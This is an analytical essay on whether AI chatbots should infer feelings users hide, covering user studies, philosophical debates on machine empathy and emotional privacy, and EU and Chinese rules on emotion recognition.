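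Some users liked having a chatbot recognise feelings they hadn't stated. One man said it had "brought up stuff that I didn't even mention", including the reasons behind his feelings, which made him feel seen and less alone. He also said he would be more willing to tell it about his past. This is some of the best evidence that people can welcome an inference about a hidden feeling, but he had chosen to discuss something personal and thought the chatbot was right.

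Participants reacted very differently when the chatbot had just failed at a task. One said it skipped over its own errors and "just reacts to my irritation", which made him feel manipulated. Another also suspected that it was trying to manage her reaction, and said this would make her less open. The chatbot may have identified their feelings correctly, but they objected to getting sympathy when they wanted a solution.

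Most participants wanted empathy in personal conversations but little when looking up facts or working. What a person wants can change within a single chat. One man asked a chatbot how to cope with his father's death and appreciated its sympathy. Later, he sometimes wanted a quick answer in the same chat, but the chatbot still treated him as if he were grieving. A woman wanted agreement when she was venting but a neutral view about her husband, and said she had "absolutely no control" over which she got.

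Participants suggested a switch to turn empathy on and off, a setting for how much empathy they received, and limits on which sensitive subjects the chatbot could bring up again. The switch would help with the man's quick questions, but it would help the woman less because she wants different responses to similar complaints and would have to predict which she needed before typing.

Almost all of these users also said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, and most did nothing to protect their privacy in those conversations. A few typed instead of speaking because they thought it was easier to get carried away in a voice conversation. Almost all already regarded the empathy as a programmed imitation, so a reminder that the chatbot has no feelings probably wouldn't make them much more careful. One man said he could tell a chatbot more because he felt no embarrassment in front of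 a computer program.

His remark fits Raveendhran and Foulk's finding that people fear judgement less from an AI. But the company that runs the chatbot may store what he tells it.

### When an employer or a clinic does the inferring

Unlike the interviewees, who chose to use their chatbots, workers and patients often can't choose whether a system infers their emotions. In *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, Roemmich and Andalibi surveyed two groups of American adults about emotion inference in both settings. One group of 300 was representative of the country by age, sex and race. The other had 385 people from minority groups, including people of colour, people of minority genders and people with mental illness. Each person judged 56 short scenarios, covering every combination of two settings, two kinds of data (images or video, and speech or text) and 14 purposes.

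People's judgements were generally unfavourable, even though the scenarios assumed consent and confidentiality. Real products may offer neither, so the survey may understate how much people would object to them. At work, people were more favourable towards inferences that would improve safety or support the mental health of staff as a group than towards medical diagnosis by an employer. The minority sample was more concerned about privacy than the representative sample, but more positive about purposes that could improve access to support and care.

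A call centre would raise these concerns for two people at once, because each recording contains a customer's voice and a worker's. Suppose an airline used software to score both. For the customer, the software would need to find irritation behind polite words, which the voice models in Luo and colleagues' study almost never did. For the agent, politeness under pressure is part of the job. A tool that reported strain in her voice to a supervisor would penalise her for a feeling she had managed properly, and she would have to hide it from the software as well as from the caller. (European law bans most emotion recognition of staff.)

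### Feelings that leave no record

Masked annoyance is hard to find in any of this evidence. A log contains the polite message and may show that the customer left, but not why. A company can report how many messages its detector flagged, but not how many people it missed, unless the company has another way to find them. Interviews reach people willing to talk about their feelings, and they can describe only the responses they noticed. If a chatbot had guessed that one of Cao and colleagues' participants was upset and softened its tone without his noticing, he couldn't have reported it.

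Companies could learn more by asking a few users directly. According to Tangermann, Chowdhury found something like this in the Claude Code leak, a prompt that asks Anthropic employees to share the transcript when they seem frustrated. Because the prompt appears only after the software has classified an employee as frustrated, the company could use the answers to find false alarms, but not to find employees who were annoyed and gave no sign of it.

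To find those people, a company would have to survey a random sample of users, whether or not its detector had flagged them. Suppose it privately asked 1,000 users at the end of a session, and 150 said they had been annoyed. If the detector had flagged 30 of those 150, it would have missed 120, and its recall would be 20%. Some users would also hide their annoyance in the survey to be polite, so the real number missed would probably be higher.

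## Whether recognising a feeling amounts to relating to the person

A company could survey its users, identify everyone who had hidden some annoyance, and then do nothing for any of them. It would know how they felt, but few people would say it had related to them. Some critics think machines can only recognise feelings and never relate to the person, however accurate they become and however kind they sound.

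Psychologists often divide empathy into three parts. Cognitive empathy is understanding what another person feels, affective empathy is sharing the feeling while knowing it is theirs, and motivational empathy, or concern, is caring how they are and being ready to help. Rubin, Arnon and colleagues (2024), in *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy*, expect AI to equal or surpass people at recognising emotions, but argue that it neither shares feelings nor cares. Some people have the same gap. Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, give the example of psychopaths, who can read feelings very well but lack remorse.

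The critics' argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Recognising a feeling means having a correct belief about what someone feels.
2. Relating to her means taking that feeling as a claim on you, and answering it.
3. Someone can have the correct belief and give no answer.
4. A machine can have something like the belief, but nothing can be a claim on it.

Steps 1 to 3 lead to a modest conclusion, that recognising is not the same as relating. Only step 4 leads to the stronger conclusion that machines can't relate at all. (FACET's gap between recognition and dialogue is a gap between two skills, so it doesn't show whether a machine with both would relate to anyone.)

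### Knowing about a headache

If a man sees his wife squinting at the window, correctly tells her she has one of her headaches, and then turns the television back up, he has recognised how she feels but still failed her.

In a 1969 essay, *Knowing and Acknowledging*, the American philosopher Stanley Cavell described what is missing. Witherspoon's *From Deflection to Acknowledgment* develops one of his examples, in which a teacher arrives late to class. She can start the lesson as if nothing had happened, or she can say, "I know I'm late. I'm sorry." She knows she is late either way, but only the apology acknowledges it. For Cavell, another person's suffering "makes a claim upon me", and acknowledging it means doing or revealing something in response.

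Acknowledgment doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The husband might acknowledge his wife's headache, promise to be quiet, and then slam a door. But his acknowledgment gave her something to hold him to, so she could accuse him of breaking his word, not just of being thoughtless.

Not everyone accepts that someone can know about a feeling without responding to it. Day (2012), in *Zhenzhi and Acknowledgment in Wang Yangming and Stanley Cavell*, compares Cavell with Wang Yangming, a Confucian philosopher of the Ming dynasty. Wang taught that people who see what a situation calls for and don't act do not yet really know it. He would say that the husband doesn't really know about the headache. His view contradicts step 1 of the argument but helps the critics, because a detector that only produces labels would then not even know what the person feels.

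Acknowledging a feeling is awkward when the person is hiding it. Witherspoon takes acknowledging someone's suffering to mean letting her know that you know. He also notes that some people conceal their suffering and would be appalled if others discovered it. Cavell's wording, "do or reveal something", is broader, so a husband could acknowledge suffering by turning the television down without a word.

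### Whether the helper must share the feeling

A thought experiment of Cavell's counts against the common argument that a machine can't relate to people because it can't feel. He imagines two brothers, First and Second, wired together so that whenever someone hurts First, Second feels the very same pain, even miles away. Second has more affective empathy than any human being could. Yet he is only in pain, not responding to his brother. To attend to First, he would have to do what anyone else does, such as look at him or ask how he is.

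Shared feeling is therefore not enough for relating to someone, though it may be necessary for some kinds of understanding. Witherspoon allows that someone who has never lost a close relative might be limited in what they can grasp of another person's grief. The same limit might apply to a machine, which has never lost anyone.

Human professionals also help people without sharing their feelings. A night nurse on her ninth call may feel only tiredness, and patients are still glad she came. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, a plan for a review of the research, points out that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. People who say AI can't be empathic because it can't feel are applying a stricter standard.

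But the nurse has an obligation as well as understanding. She came because it is her job, and if she had ignored the bell, the patient could have complained about her. The comparison with professionals therefore removes feeling as a requirement for relating to a person, but not obligation.

Rubin and colleagues cite research on an online therapy programme that patients used with some support from a therapist. Patients' relationship with the programme predicted how much their symptoms improved, while their relationship with the therapist predicted whether they kept up the treatment. These are correlations, and patients who were already improving may have liked the programme more. Still, they fit the idea that software can provide techniques while a person gives patients a reason to continue.

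### Sympathy that costs nothing

Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, made a more specific case against machines in a short 2023 article. Tagesson and Stenseke (2024) quote her main points and reply to them in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* Perry starts from the finding that people value a sympathetic reply less once they learn that an AI wrote it. Her two explanations are that nobody is really sharing the recipient's joy or pain, and that "AI entails no emotional or time cost", so its sympathy can't show that the recipient matters to anyone in particular.

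Suppose a woman makes the effort to write long, thoughtful messages to eight in ten of the people she cares about when they are in trouble, and to one in ten of the people she doesn't care about. Receiving such a message is fairly good evidence that she cares about the recipient, because she is eight times as likely to write one to someone she cares about. A chatbot sends one to everybody, so receiving it is no evidence that the recipient is special.

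In this example, the message is informative because the writer is selective. Effort matters only because it makes people selective. Tagesson and Stenseke propose getting around the problem with a personalised system that treats one user as more important than anyone else and grows more empathetic as they get to know each other. But if a company gives every customer a devoted companion, that devotion again isn't evidence of anything about the customer who receives it.

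They also cite a study in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathetic and more willing to hug someone from another group. They doubt that the people hugged would value the hug less if they knew what the huggers believed. That is probably true, but each hug still took a particular person's time and attention, whatever that person believed about empathy.

Perry (2026) argues in *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* that people value empathy partly because it predicts how someone will treat them later. A friend who gives up an evening to listen will probably help again next month. In her experiments, the more human effort people perceived in a response, the more empathy, trust and support they reported.

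This version rules out less for machines than the original does. An assistant's record of answering every night for a year is also evidence that it will answer tomorrow. But that is evidence about the company's service, which the company can end with a month's notice. The argument about cost therefore shows that a chatbot's kind words are poor evidence of concern, but not that concern in a machine is impossible.

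### An obstacle in principle

Montemayor and colleagues claim that AI cannot empathise, at least in medicine. They describe clinical empathy as using emotion to imagine what a particular moment is like for a particular patient, and they cite three benefits. First, it can help patients disclose more, because they often hint at a concern before stating it. Someone might say very anxiously that a headache "just kept coming back", and say more only if the doctor seems to notice the anxiety. Second, patients who sense that their doctor is genuinely worried trust her more, and those who trust her are more likely to follow the treatment. Third, cancer patients who felt that a doctor empathised while giving the diagnosis coped better afterwards.

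All three benefits depend on the patient feeling that someone is paying attention at that moment. The paper concedes that the person giving empathy doesn't need to feel anything in particular, and that attending to their own feelings can even get in the way. They do need to attend to the patient because they intend to help. The paper argues that AI has no such intention, so when its reply helps, it does so only by accident. The same would be true even of a conscious machine built on chips.

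"By accident" is too strong. Developers train a chatbot to respond to distress, so its response is no more accidental than a smoke alarm going off in a fire. The intention to help still belongs to the developers, which is a real difference between a chatbot and a nurse. But that difference doesn't mean patients would lose the three benefits, since according to the paper those depend on what the patient feels.

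The paper also says that AI can infer feelings only by matching other people's expressions to its own internal states. It predates ChatGPT, and this doesn't describe language models, which learn from text how people in many situations talk and feel. Anthropic researchers also found separate patterns inside Claude for its own side of a conversation and the other speaker's.

Montemayor and colleagues also make an ethical argument that these objections don't refute. Health systems are short of money. If they can call a program "empathy", they have an excuse to pay for fewer hours of human attention, and patients may stop expecting that attention. Montemayor and colleagues would accept a similar program under an honest name, as a kind of smart journal that gives "AI feedback on emotions".

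### What a machine can do instead

*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI's expressions of empathy can do people good, and sets aside whether AI can really be empathic. A chatbot doesn't tire, and people confide in it more readily than in other people. In the researchers' trials, ChatGPT also showed no reluctance to sympathise with strangers and no preference for one ethnic or religious group over another. Those trials were informal, so they are weak evidence of impartiality.

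They also see dangers. People who get used to tireless sympathy may find their friends' sympathy grudging. They may rely on AI to comfort others and get worse at comforting people themselves. A chatbot that validates everyone will also validate someone who wants to exploit his partner. A company that hides the source of the sympathy is being dishonest.

None of this contradicts the critics. A lonely man may sleep better after talking to a chatbot that doesn't relate to him at all. To reject step 4, someone has to argue that relating consists entirely in what people do for each other over time, so a system that did enough of it would be relating. Parks and colleagues, whose paper the company Inflection AI funded, don't argue this, because they are describing emotional intelligence. But they stress abilities that show only over several turns, such as keeping up rapport and repairing a misstep.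 Applying their functional approach to relating gives a list like this one.

| Part of relating | What the airline's chatbot could do | The critics' reply |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering | Keep a record of the three wrong answers, so that the customer needn't explain again | The record is a file that the airline can edit or delete |
| Adjusting | Drop the cheerful tone and write plainly | It would do the same for anyone |
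| Repairing | Admit the mistakes and ask what it misunderstood | It regrets nothing |
| Following through | Write the next day to check that the new ticket arrived | A timer sent the message |

Fabes, Martin and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* that a long relationship with an AI companion changes the user through her nervous system, but changes only stored text on the AI's side. The model's parameters stay the same. When a companion app sends a good-morning message, a scheduling system outside the model has triggered it.

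The file and the timer don't settle the question, because someone who cares about you might use both. A forgetful friend who wants to know how you are may write down the date of your operation and set an alarm to call you. In a companion app, the user or the company set the timer, so it matters as a clue to whose concern, if anyone's, is behind the message. In the Harvard Gazette's *If you're boring, it's good to know that you're being boring* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz calls chatbot empathy a simulation, with "no one who cares about you" behind the screen.

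In the airline chat, the customer can hold the airline responsible, though not the chatbot. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) describes relationships with AI as "layered" because the provider behind the system shapes what it does. If the chatbot writes, "We gave you three wrong answers, and an agent will ring you within the hour," the airline has acknowledged her complaint, much as it would in a letter, and she can hold it to the promised call. A message that said only "I can see that you're frustrated" would give her no promise to hold the airline to.

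How much relating is needed also depends on the role. Earp and colleagues imagine a lonely, depressed user whose chatbot replies that it can't discuss his personal life. That would seem like a fault in a wellness app, but it might be a sensible limit for a maths tutor. The airline customer doesn't need a lasting bond. A human agent she will never speak to again could treat her annoyance as something he owes her a response to, and deal with it in five minutes. Step 2 is therefore right to require a response but not a long relationship. The stricter requirement is more fitting for a companion that promises to be there for years.

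### Leaving room for what is not understood

Arman (2026), in *Empathy as Predictive Misalignment Tolerance*, draws on two philosophers who question an assumption both sides have made so far, that more understanding is better. Dan Zahavi holds that empathy means experiencing another person as another, without absorbing her experience into one's own. Emmanuel Levinas holds that there is always more to other people than anyone can grasp, and that the ethical relation depends on this. Trying to understand someone completely would then wrong her in the name of empathy. *Why care resists coding* reports a related worry among care ethicists, that empathisers project their own feelings onto people who may have less power.

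This point concerns understanding people. The airline customer would be delighted if the chatbot fully understood her ticket problem, but she might object if it told her what her irritation was really about.

Arman proposes that empathy in a long conversation consists in tolerating some misunderstanding and repairing it when it grows too large. A simple rule sets how much to tolerate:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η(σ(Δₜ) − σ*)

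Here Δₜ is the gap between the two speakers' interpretations at turn t, and θₜ is the gap they tolerate before one of them rephrases or asks for clarification. σ(Δₜ) measures how much the gap has varied recently, σ* is the target for that variation, and η sets how fast the tolerance changes. If the gap varies more than the target, the tolerance increases. That seems backwards for some users, because a person whom the system interprets correctly one minute and badly misinterprets the next would get fewer clarifications.

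Arman presents the rule as a way of thinking, and it did not beat a fixed threshold in either of two tests on everyday dialogues with added noise. "Repair" in those tests meant giving less weight to a suspect line rather than asking anyone a question. It did harm when there was little noise but helped preserve the gist when there was a lot. The tests don't show whether people would feel better understood by a system built this way. But Arman makes one useful demand, that users should be able to see and change how readily a system treats them as understood.

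The idea is most useful for ambivalence. A woman whose father has died after a long illness may be both heartbroken and relieved. She has no decision to make. A reply that explains away her relief or hurries her towards acceptance implies that one of her feelings is a mistake. A better reply would name both feelings if she has, and let her say which, if either, she wants to talk about. The system doesn't need to work out how much of each she feels, and she may not know herself.

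The smoker who calls cigarettes his only break is different, because he keeps smoking while he is undecided. Even so, a system that classes him as "really" wanting to quit has decided for him the question he is stuck on. Motivational interviewing also leans towards change, but it keeps both sides in view. Someone who must decide about surgery by Friday needs the facts about the operation, and perhaps a reminder of the date, as well as room to think.

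### What evidence could settle

Step 4 depends partly on what we mean by relating to someone. If taking a feeling as a claim requires someone who could be blamed for ignoring it, then today's chatbots don't relate to anyone, and no study of satisfied users could show otherwise. If it is enough to remember, repair and follow through reliably, then they already relate to people a little. It would be odd to expect a recognition benchmark to settle which definition is right.

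Experiments could show whether people lose anything when the helper is a machine, but the usual ones don't. According to AusDoc's *We've built a system where AI provides the empathy*, raters judged AI replies more empathic than those of health professionals in 13 of 15 studies, but the studies compared written replies. The University of Leicester's *AI is beating doctors at empathy* recommends research on patients' outcomes and long-term relationships with their doctors.

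Researchers could test for Montemayor and colleagues' three benefits by randomly assigning people with a chronic illness to regular messages from a nurse, from a warm AI that says it is an AI, or from a plain automated reminder. Over six months they would count the doses each patient took and the worrying symptoms each disclosed, and ask how patients coped with bad news. If the warm AI did no better than the reminder, its sympathy would have added no measurable benefit. If it did as well as the nurse, that would be evidence against the claim that these benefits need a human being, although only the nurse could have cared whether the patients took their tablets.

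## Whether AI should look behind what a person chooses to show

Even a chatbot that helped its users as much as a nurse does would need a reason to look for feelings they had chosen not to show. The airline customer could have written that she was annoyed, but she chose to write "No worries". A system that infers annoyance from her earlier messages disregards that choice.

### What people could gain

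Detection is most useful when the record contains no sign that anything went wrong. Suppose a man asks an assistant for a letter to his landlord about a broken boiler. The letter is accurate and well written, but much more aggressive than he wanted. He assumes he explained himself badly, types "ok thanks" and never sends it. A rule that offers help after several failed answers would miss this. A system that noticed his flat reply might offer a gentler version before he gave up, although plenty of satisfied people also type "ok thanks".

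Safety is a stronger reason. Someone thinking about suicide may say she is just tired, because she doesn't want to frighten anyone or fears what they would do if they knew. If a system takes her at her word, she may die. That risk justifies looking harder for danger than for irritation, but it doesn't justify every response to a suspicion.

Some people can't say what they feel. In her doctoral thesis *Emotional privacy* (2026), the philosopher Alexandra Prégent mostly criticises emotion recognition but accepts that it may be desirable in residential dementia care. Residents may no longer be able to tell anyone that they are in pain or afraid, and a system that detected their distress could bring help sooner. A carer who learns of a resident's pain this way isn't overriding a choice to conceal it. The airline customer, by contrast, can say that she is annoyed and prefers not to.

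People with alexithymia have trouble identifying and describing their own feelings. A man who knows only that he feels bad might find it useful if an assistant suggested "disappointed". But he would also have trouble recognizing and rejecting a wrong suggestion, and a system trained on typical speakers may misread him more often if he expresses himself unusually. It would make sense to keep such a feature off by default and let him turn it on for himself.

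### Error, manipulation and surveillance

The most familiar objection is that AI systems misread people's feelings. IFOW's *When machines misread our feelings* (2025) warns that these systems treat surface cues, such as a raised voice or a change in typing speed, as evidence of what someone feels. False alarms are a particular problem for uncommon feelings. More accurate systems would weaken this objection but make manipulation easier.

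Suppose a woman contacts her gym to cancel her membership, and software detects that she feels guilty about it. The gym's chatbot could then remind her of the goals she set in January. The more accurately the software detects her guilt, the better the chatbot can time that reminder. *A Duty of Loyalty for Emotion Data* (2025) proposes a legal duty of loyalty for companies that handle data about people's emotions. Under such a duty, the gym could use what it knows to make cancelling less awkward, but not to talk her out of cancelling.

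Surveillance can do harm even if nobody uses the data to sell anything, because people start performing for the machine. *How AI-Powered Emotional Surveillance Can Threaten Personal Autonomy and Democracy* (Uguz, 2025) describes a trial in which thousands of schoolchildren in China wore brain-scanning headbands meant to detect inattention. The headbands gave children a reason to pay attention, or at least to pretend to. Uguz also mentions iBorderCtrl, a border-control system with emotion recognition that was tested in the European Union. A traveller afraid of flying would have good reason to hide her nerves from it.

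Better models, a duty of loyalty and limits on monitoring could each reduce one of these problems. Prégent argues, more unusually, that an emotion reader would do harm even if it never made a mistake.

### A perfect emotion reader

In *Technosocial risks of ‘ideal’ emotion recognition technologies* (2026), Prégent imagines a system that combines signals from the face, voice, behaviour and body, adjusts to each person and culture, and reliably infers what people feel as they feel it. She sets aside bias and inaccuracy to ask what would be wrong with a system that worked.

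Her answer depends on the difference between spontaneous expressions, which people can't help, and intentional ones. For example, a mother may smile at a toddler to get him to take a few more steps, and the smile encourages him whether she is delighted or exhausted. Prégent compares intentional expressions to speech acts, things people do by speaking, such as promising or warning. An expression can direct someone's attention or commit a person to a course of action, as well as show a feeling.

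Suppose a man has shouted at his brother and comes to apologise. He knows he was wrong and means to do better, but he is still irritated. He lowers his eyes and speaks softly, and ordinarily his brother would accept the apology. If a device on the table correctly detects his irritation and displays it, the brother may decide the apology is fake, even though the man meant it.

For Prégent, an apology is sincere if the person stands by it and acts on it over time, whatever they feel while making it. People often forgive before their resentment has gone, or promise to be patient when they know they will struggle to be. She calls these expressions aspirational. A device that reports only what someone feels in the moment can make an honest commitment look like a lie.

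Reassurance and politeness can also depend on hiding a feeling. A father frightened by his daughter's fever speaks calmly so that she won't be frightened too. A teacher hides her frustration so that a struggling pupil will keep trying. Two colleagues who irritate each other smile and get on with the work. In each case, everyone may be better off because the feeling stays hidden, and an AI that accurately reported it would undo the effort.

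Prégent considers the objection that people also use friendly expressions to deceive. She grants that closer scrutiny may be justified in a few high-stakes settings that already have rules and accountability, but she doesn't want it to spread to ordinary life. Another objection is that an apology without remorse deserves to fail. In her thesis, she replies that police officers and doctors sometimes have to apologise to so many bereaved families that they no longer feel remorse every time. A family may still value the apology if the officer delivers it well.

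The hardest objection is that people would adapt, as they have to other technologies, and might learn to ignore a flash of irritation on a screen. Prégent replies that the new customs wouldn't be equivalent to the old ones. If people judged apologies by detected feelings, nobody could take responsibility for a position before fully feeling it.

This reply is only partly convincing. A wife can often tell that her husband is still annoyed when he apologises, and she may accept the apology anyway because she knows that he means it. Seeing his annoyance doesn't force her to judge him by it. The damage comes when people treat the AI's reading of his emotions as the final word on his sincerity, which is likely, though not inevitable, if the machine has a reputation for never being wrong.

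Some of the harm in her apology example also comes from the device's incomplete reading. If the man feels both irritation and regret, a device that displays only "irritation" misses the regret. A better one would display both, and his brother might find that reassuring. Prégent would still object, because she doesn't think the brother should be checking the man's feelings against his words at all.

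### Who sees the reading

Prégent's thesis develops this argument into a case for a moral right to emotional privacy. A technology violates this right when it takes away a person's control over how easily her feelings can be read, but a perceptive friend who notices that she is upset does not. A strong enough reason can outweigh the right.

One of Prégent's scenarios tests whether consent makes a difference. Alfred wears glasses and a watch that monitor his stress. At dinner with close friends, the devices detect signs of sexual desire when a friend's spouse speaks, and his phone displays "arousal spike (87%)" where two other guests can see it. He chose to wear the devices, and he has done nothing wrong. Prégent argues that someone can consent to a particular disclosure, such as emotion screening at an airport checkpoint, but that consent alone can't justify making a person's feelings readable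 in ordinary social life, because other people also benefit when feelings stay partly hidden.

Her practical advice for Alfred is much milder than this implies. She recommends that the devices stop sending notifications and let him look at his results in private. That would solve most of the problem, which suggests that showing the reading to other people does more harm than producing it.

The distinction matters for chatbots because a chat usually has no audience. When the airline customer types "No worries", she isn't protecting the chatbot's feelings or preserving a friendship with it. Prégent's argument therefore applies more to a chatbot that labels her an "angry customer" in a note to the next human agent than to one that quietly changes its tone, because the agent would then interpret her polite words with that label already in mind.

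Prégent suggests three principles for regulators. People should keep reasonable control over how others interpret their expressions. When an expression serves a social purpose, as in an apology, what the person is doing should count for more than what she feels. Institutions shouldn't penalise people for feelings that don't match the attitude they express. In the thesis's conclusion, Prégent adds that the concept may also be relevant to systems that only partly work, if they make feelings easier to read than before. Prégent also suggests further research on conversational agents.

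### Emotions as private information

Menges and Weber-Guskar (2025), in *Digital Emotion Detection, Privacy, and the Law*, ask the narrower question of how European data protection law should treat information about emotions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has two levels of protection for data about identifiable people. Companies may process ordinary personal data, such as which employees cycle to work, if they follow general principles such as having a definite purpose and collecting no more than they need. The special categories include health, political opinions and sexual orientation, but not emotions. Companies may not process data in these categories unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

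Menges and Weber-Guskar think anonymous emotion data needs no special protection. Their example is an advertising screen at Piccadilly Circus in London with a camera that is said to detect the emotions of passers-by. If the camera records only that a face is angry, the data could describe any of millions of people.

They argue that emotion data linked to an identifiable person should join the special categories of personal data. Their first reason is that some of it already reveals information the law protects. A persistently low mood is part of depression, and an excessive fear of pictures of spiders is part of a phobia. Someone who reacts to a politician's posters with fear and anger also reveals a political opinion.

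Their second reason is that emotions need protection for the same reasons as health or religion. Others can use them to discriminate, for example by refusing to hire someone who often seems sad. People also build relationships by choosing whom to tell about their emotions. For example, a woman might admit to a friend that visiting her sick grandparents disgusts her and that she is ashamed of this. She is trusting him with something she wouldn't tell a colleague. If everyone could detect her disgust, she couldn't show that trust by telling him.

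Almost any information could serve either purpose. A hostile government might discriminate against cyclists, for instance. Menges and Weber-Guskar reply that the law should consider how likely misuse is, and that misuse of emotion data is likely enough. Their reply is persuasive for lasting patterns but less so for passing moods. A note that a customer was annoyed about a misspelt ticket is hardly more sensitive than a note that she cycles. But a year of such notes might reveal that she is depressed, so limits on how long companies may keep them could matter as much as limits on collecting them.

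Menges and Weber-Guskar worry about what others learn and keep, while Prégent worries about whether people can still use their expressions to do things such as apologize. Either harm can occur without the other. If a crowd used a phone app to check a minister's remorse and the app deleted every reading immediately, no record would remain, but her apology might still fail. If an insurer secretly bought people's mood records, it could charge them more, though their apologies would work as before. For annoyance typed to a chatbot, the greater risk is to privacy, because the company can keep the transcript for years.

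Menges and Weber-Guskar focus on cameras, which can suggest that someone is angry but not what she is angry about. A chat transcript usually shows both. By their reasoning, emotion inferred from a conversation is harder to keep anonymous than emotion inferred from a face in a crowd.

### "People do this all the time"

Friends and shopkeepers notice feelings people try to hide, and nobody accuses them of violating a right. Jesper Ryberg made a similar argument about security cameras. He asked how a camera wrongs anyone by recording a street that someone may watch from her window. As Prégent recounts, Annabelle Lever answered that the state has coercive power over citizens and needs democratic justification for using it. Benjamin Goold answered that institutions can monitor people and keep records. Ryberg replied that neither had explained why a camera violates privacy when a neighbour doesn't.

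Prégent tries to answer his challenge by comparing how people and machines read emotions. People interpret an expression as part of an exchange, can ask about it and may change their minds ("I thought she was angry but now she only seems tired"), whereas a machine classifies signals and gives a diagnosis. She also argues that many small improvements can create something new, as they did when mobile phones became smartphones and calls became a minor function.

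Prégent's comparison suits a camera in a hospital corridor better than a chatbot. A language model interprets a customer's words in the context of the conversation, and it can ask what the customer meant and take back a wrong guess. Prégent also assumes that a fully functional emotion-reading system has passed the point at which improvement becomes a new practice, but this doesn't show whether today's chatbots have passed it.

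Scale, storage and unequal power give a more practical answer to Ryberg, but some matter more than others. Scale multiplies the benefits of reading feelings as well as the harms, so it can't settle the question alone. But it also removes the variety among observers that protects people from any one observer's mistakes. If a human agent misreads a customer, she may get a more perceptive agent next time, but if an airline uses the same model for every chat, the model may misread her every time.

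Storage makes a clearer difference. A human agent will probably have forgotten a customer's irritation by the end of his shift, but a database will still contain a record of it when the company decides which customers deserve a discount. This objection applies only to keeping the inference, so a chatbot that adjusted one reply and stored nothing would avoid it.

Unequal power matters most, whether or not a machine is involved. Few people mind if a sister notices that they are unhappy at work, but many would mind if their manager noticed and used it against them. Software makes it easy for a manager to watch everyone all day, and employees can't watch the manager back. The argument that people already read each other's emotions is therefore a weak defense of an employer's monitoring system, but a fairly strong defense of a chatbot that drops its cheerful tone when it detects unhappiness and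 keeps no record of what it detected.

### Three ways to use the same guess

Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether she can claim tax relief for working at home. Its first two answers are long and miss the point. Her messages shrink to a few words, and after the second answer she writes "fine" and asks again. The assistant infers that she is irritated. It could act on that guess in at least three ways.

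The AI could give the user shorter answers without telling her why. This spares her any discussion of her feelings, and a tactful person might do the same. If the AI's guess about her feelings is wrong and she was only typing on a crowded bus, a short answer may still suit her. But if that answer omits an exception that applies to her, she may lose money and never learn why.

Silence also makes it hard to tell considerate adjustments from manipulative ones. One test is whether the company would be willing to tell users what it does. A company would be willing to say that it gives shorter answers when users' messages get shorter, but not that it stops mentioning fees when they sound tired.

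The assistant could ask, "Is this not what you needed?" The question is about the answer, so she can reply, "No, I'm self-employed" and get what she came for without saying how she feels. She can also say that the answer was fine, and the assistant should accept that. It could ask whenever someone repeats a question, without needing to infer an emotion. "Did that answer your question?" would be gentler because it doesn't presume that something went wrong. Asking too often would also be irritating.

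Or it could say, "You seem angry." Now she has to confirm it, deny it or ignore it, and an irritated denial will look like confirmation. Even if the assistant is right, it has replaced the attitude she chose to present with its own reading, which is what Prégent objects to. It has also reduced her state to one word, when she may be annoyed with the assistant and anxious about the tax bill. The remark would be reasonable if she had just written that she was furious, or if she were using an app to practise difficult conversations and had asked how she came across.

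The assessment would change if she seemed to be in danger. If she had mentioned writing goodbye letters to her children, quietly shortening the answers would be a terrible response, and the assistant should ask plainly whether she is thinking about suicide. It could base the question on what she wrote, without telling her what she feels.

### What European law covers

The EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions since 2 February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act's preamble cites the imbalance of power at work and in education, and doubts about the systems' reliability. More accurate systems would reduce those doubts but would not change the imbalance of power.

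The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a person's face or voice. The wording of the ban doesn't mention biometric data, but the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 apply the same limit to it. On that reading, the ban stops an employer's software from inferring a worker's mood from the rhythm of her typing, but not from the words she types. The guidelines don't bind the courts, which could interpret the ban more broadly.

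The ban also doesn't cover call-centre customers, in their case because they aren't the ones at work. In the Commission's own example, a call centre may not use voice analysis to track its employees' anger, but the ban doesn't prevent it from tracking its customers' anger or impatience.

The Commission interprets the medical and safety exceptions narrowly. The exceptions don't cover general monitoring of workers for stress or burnout, and safety means protecting life and health, not preventing theft. Under the Act, physical states such as pain and fatigue aren't emotions, so the ban doesn't apply to a system that only warns drowsy lorry drivers.

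Another of Prégent's scenarios shows how hard the safety exception could be to apply. Marie, a senior surgeon in the middle of a custody dispute, arrives at the hospital glad to concentrate on her work. In front of her colleagues, a screen linked to the hospital's emotion monitors labels her "Not emotionally ready to proceed" and temporarily stops her from signing orders. The hospital might try to rely on the exception by saying that it is protecting patients. Prégent would prefer a check whose result only Marie sees, unless the hospital could show that nothing less would keep patients safe.

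Since 2 August 2026, the Act has required companies that use emotion recognition on customers' voices to tell those customers that the system is in use. The companies don't have to disclose the results, so a customer may know that software is checking her voice for anger without knowing that it has classified her as angry.

The Act also treats permitted emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings duties such as managing risks and ensuring human oversight. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, has delayed these duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to emotion recognition. The amendment did not delay the ban or the duty to inform people.

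### What Chinese rules require

Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that China's rules on human-like AI services require platforms to detect emotional distress and intervene in crises. The rules took effect on 15 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they cover services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to provide ongoing emotional interaction.

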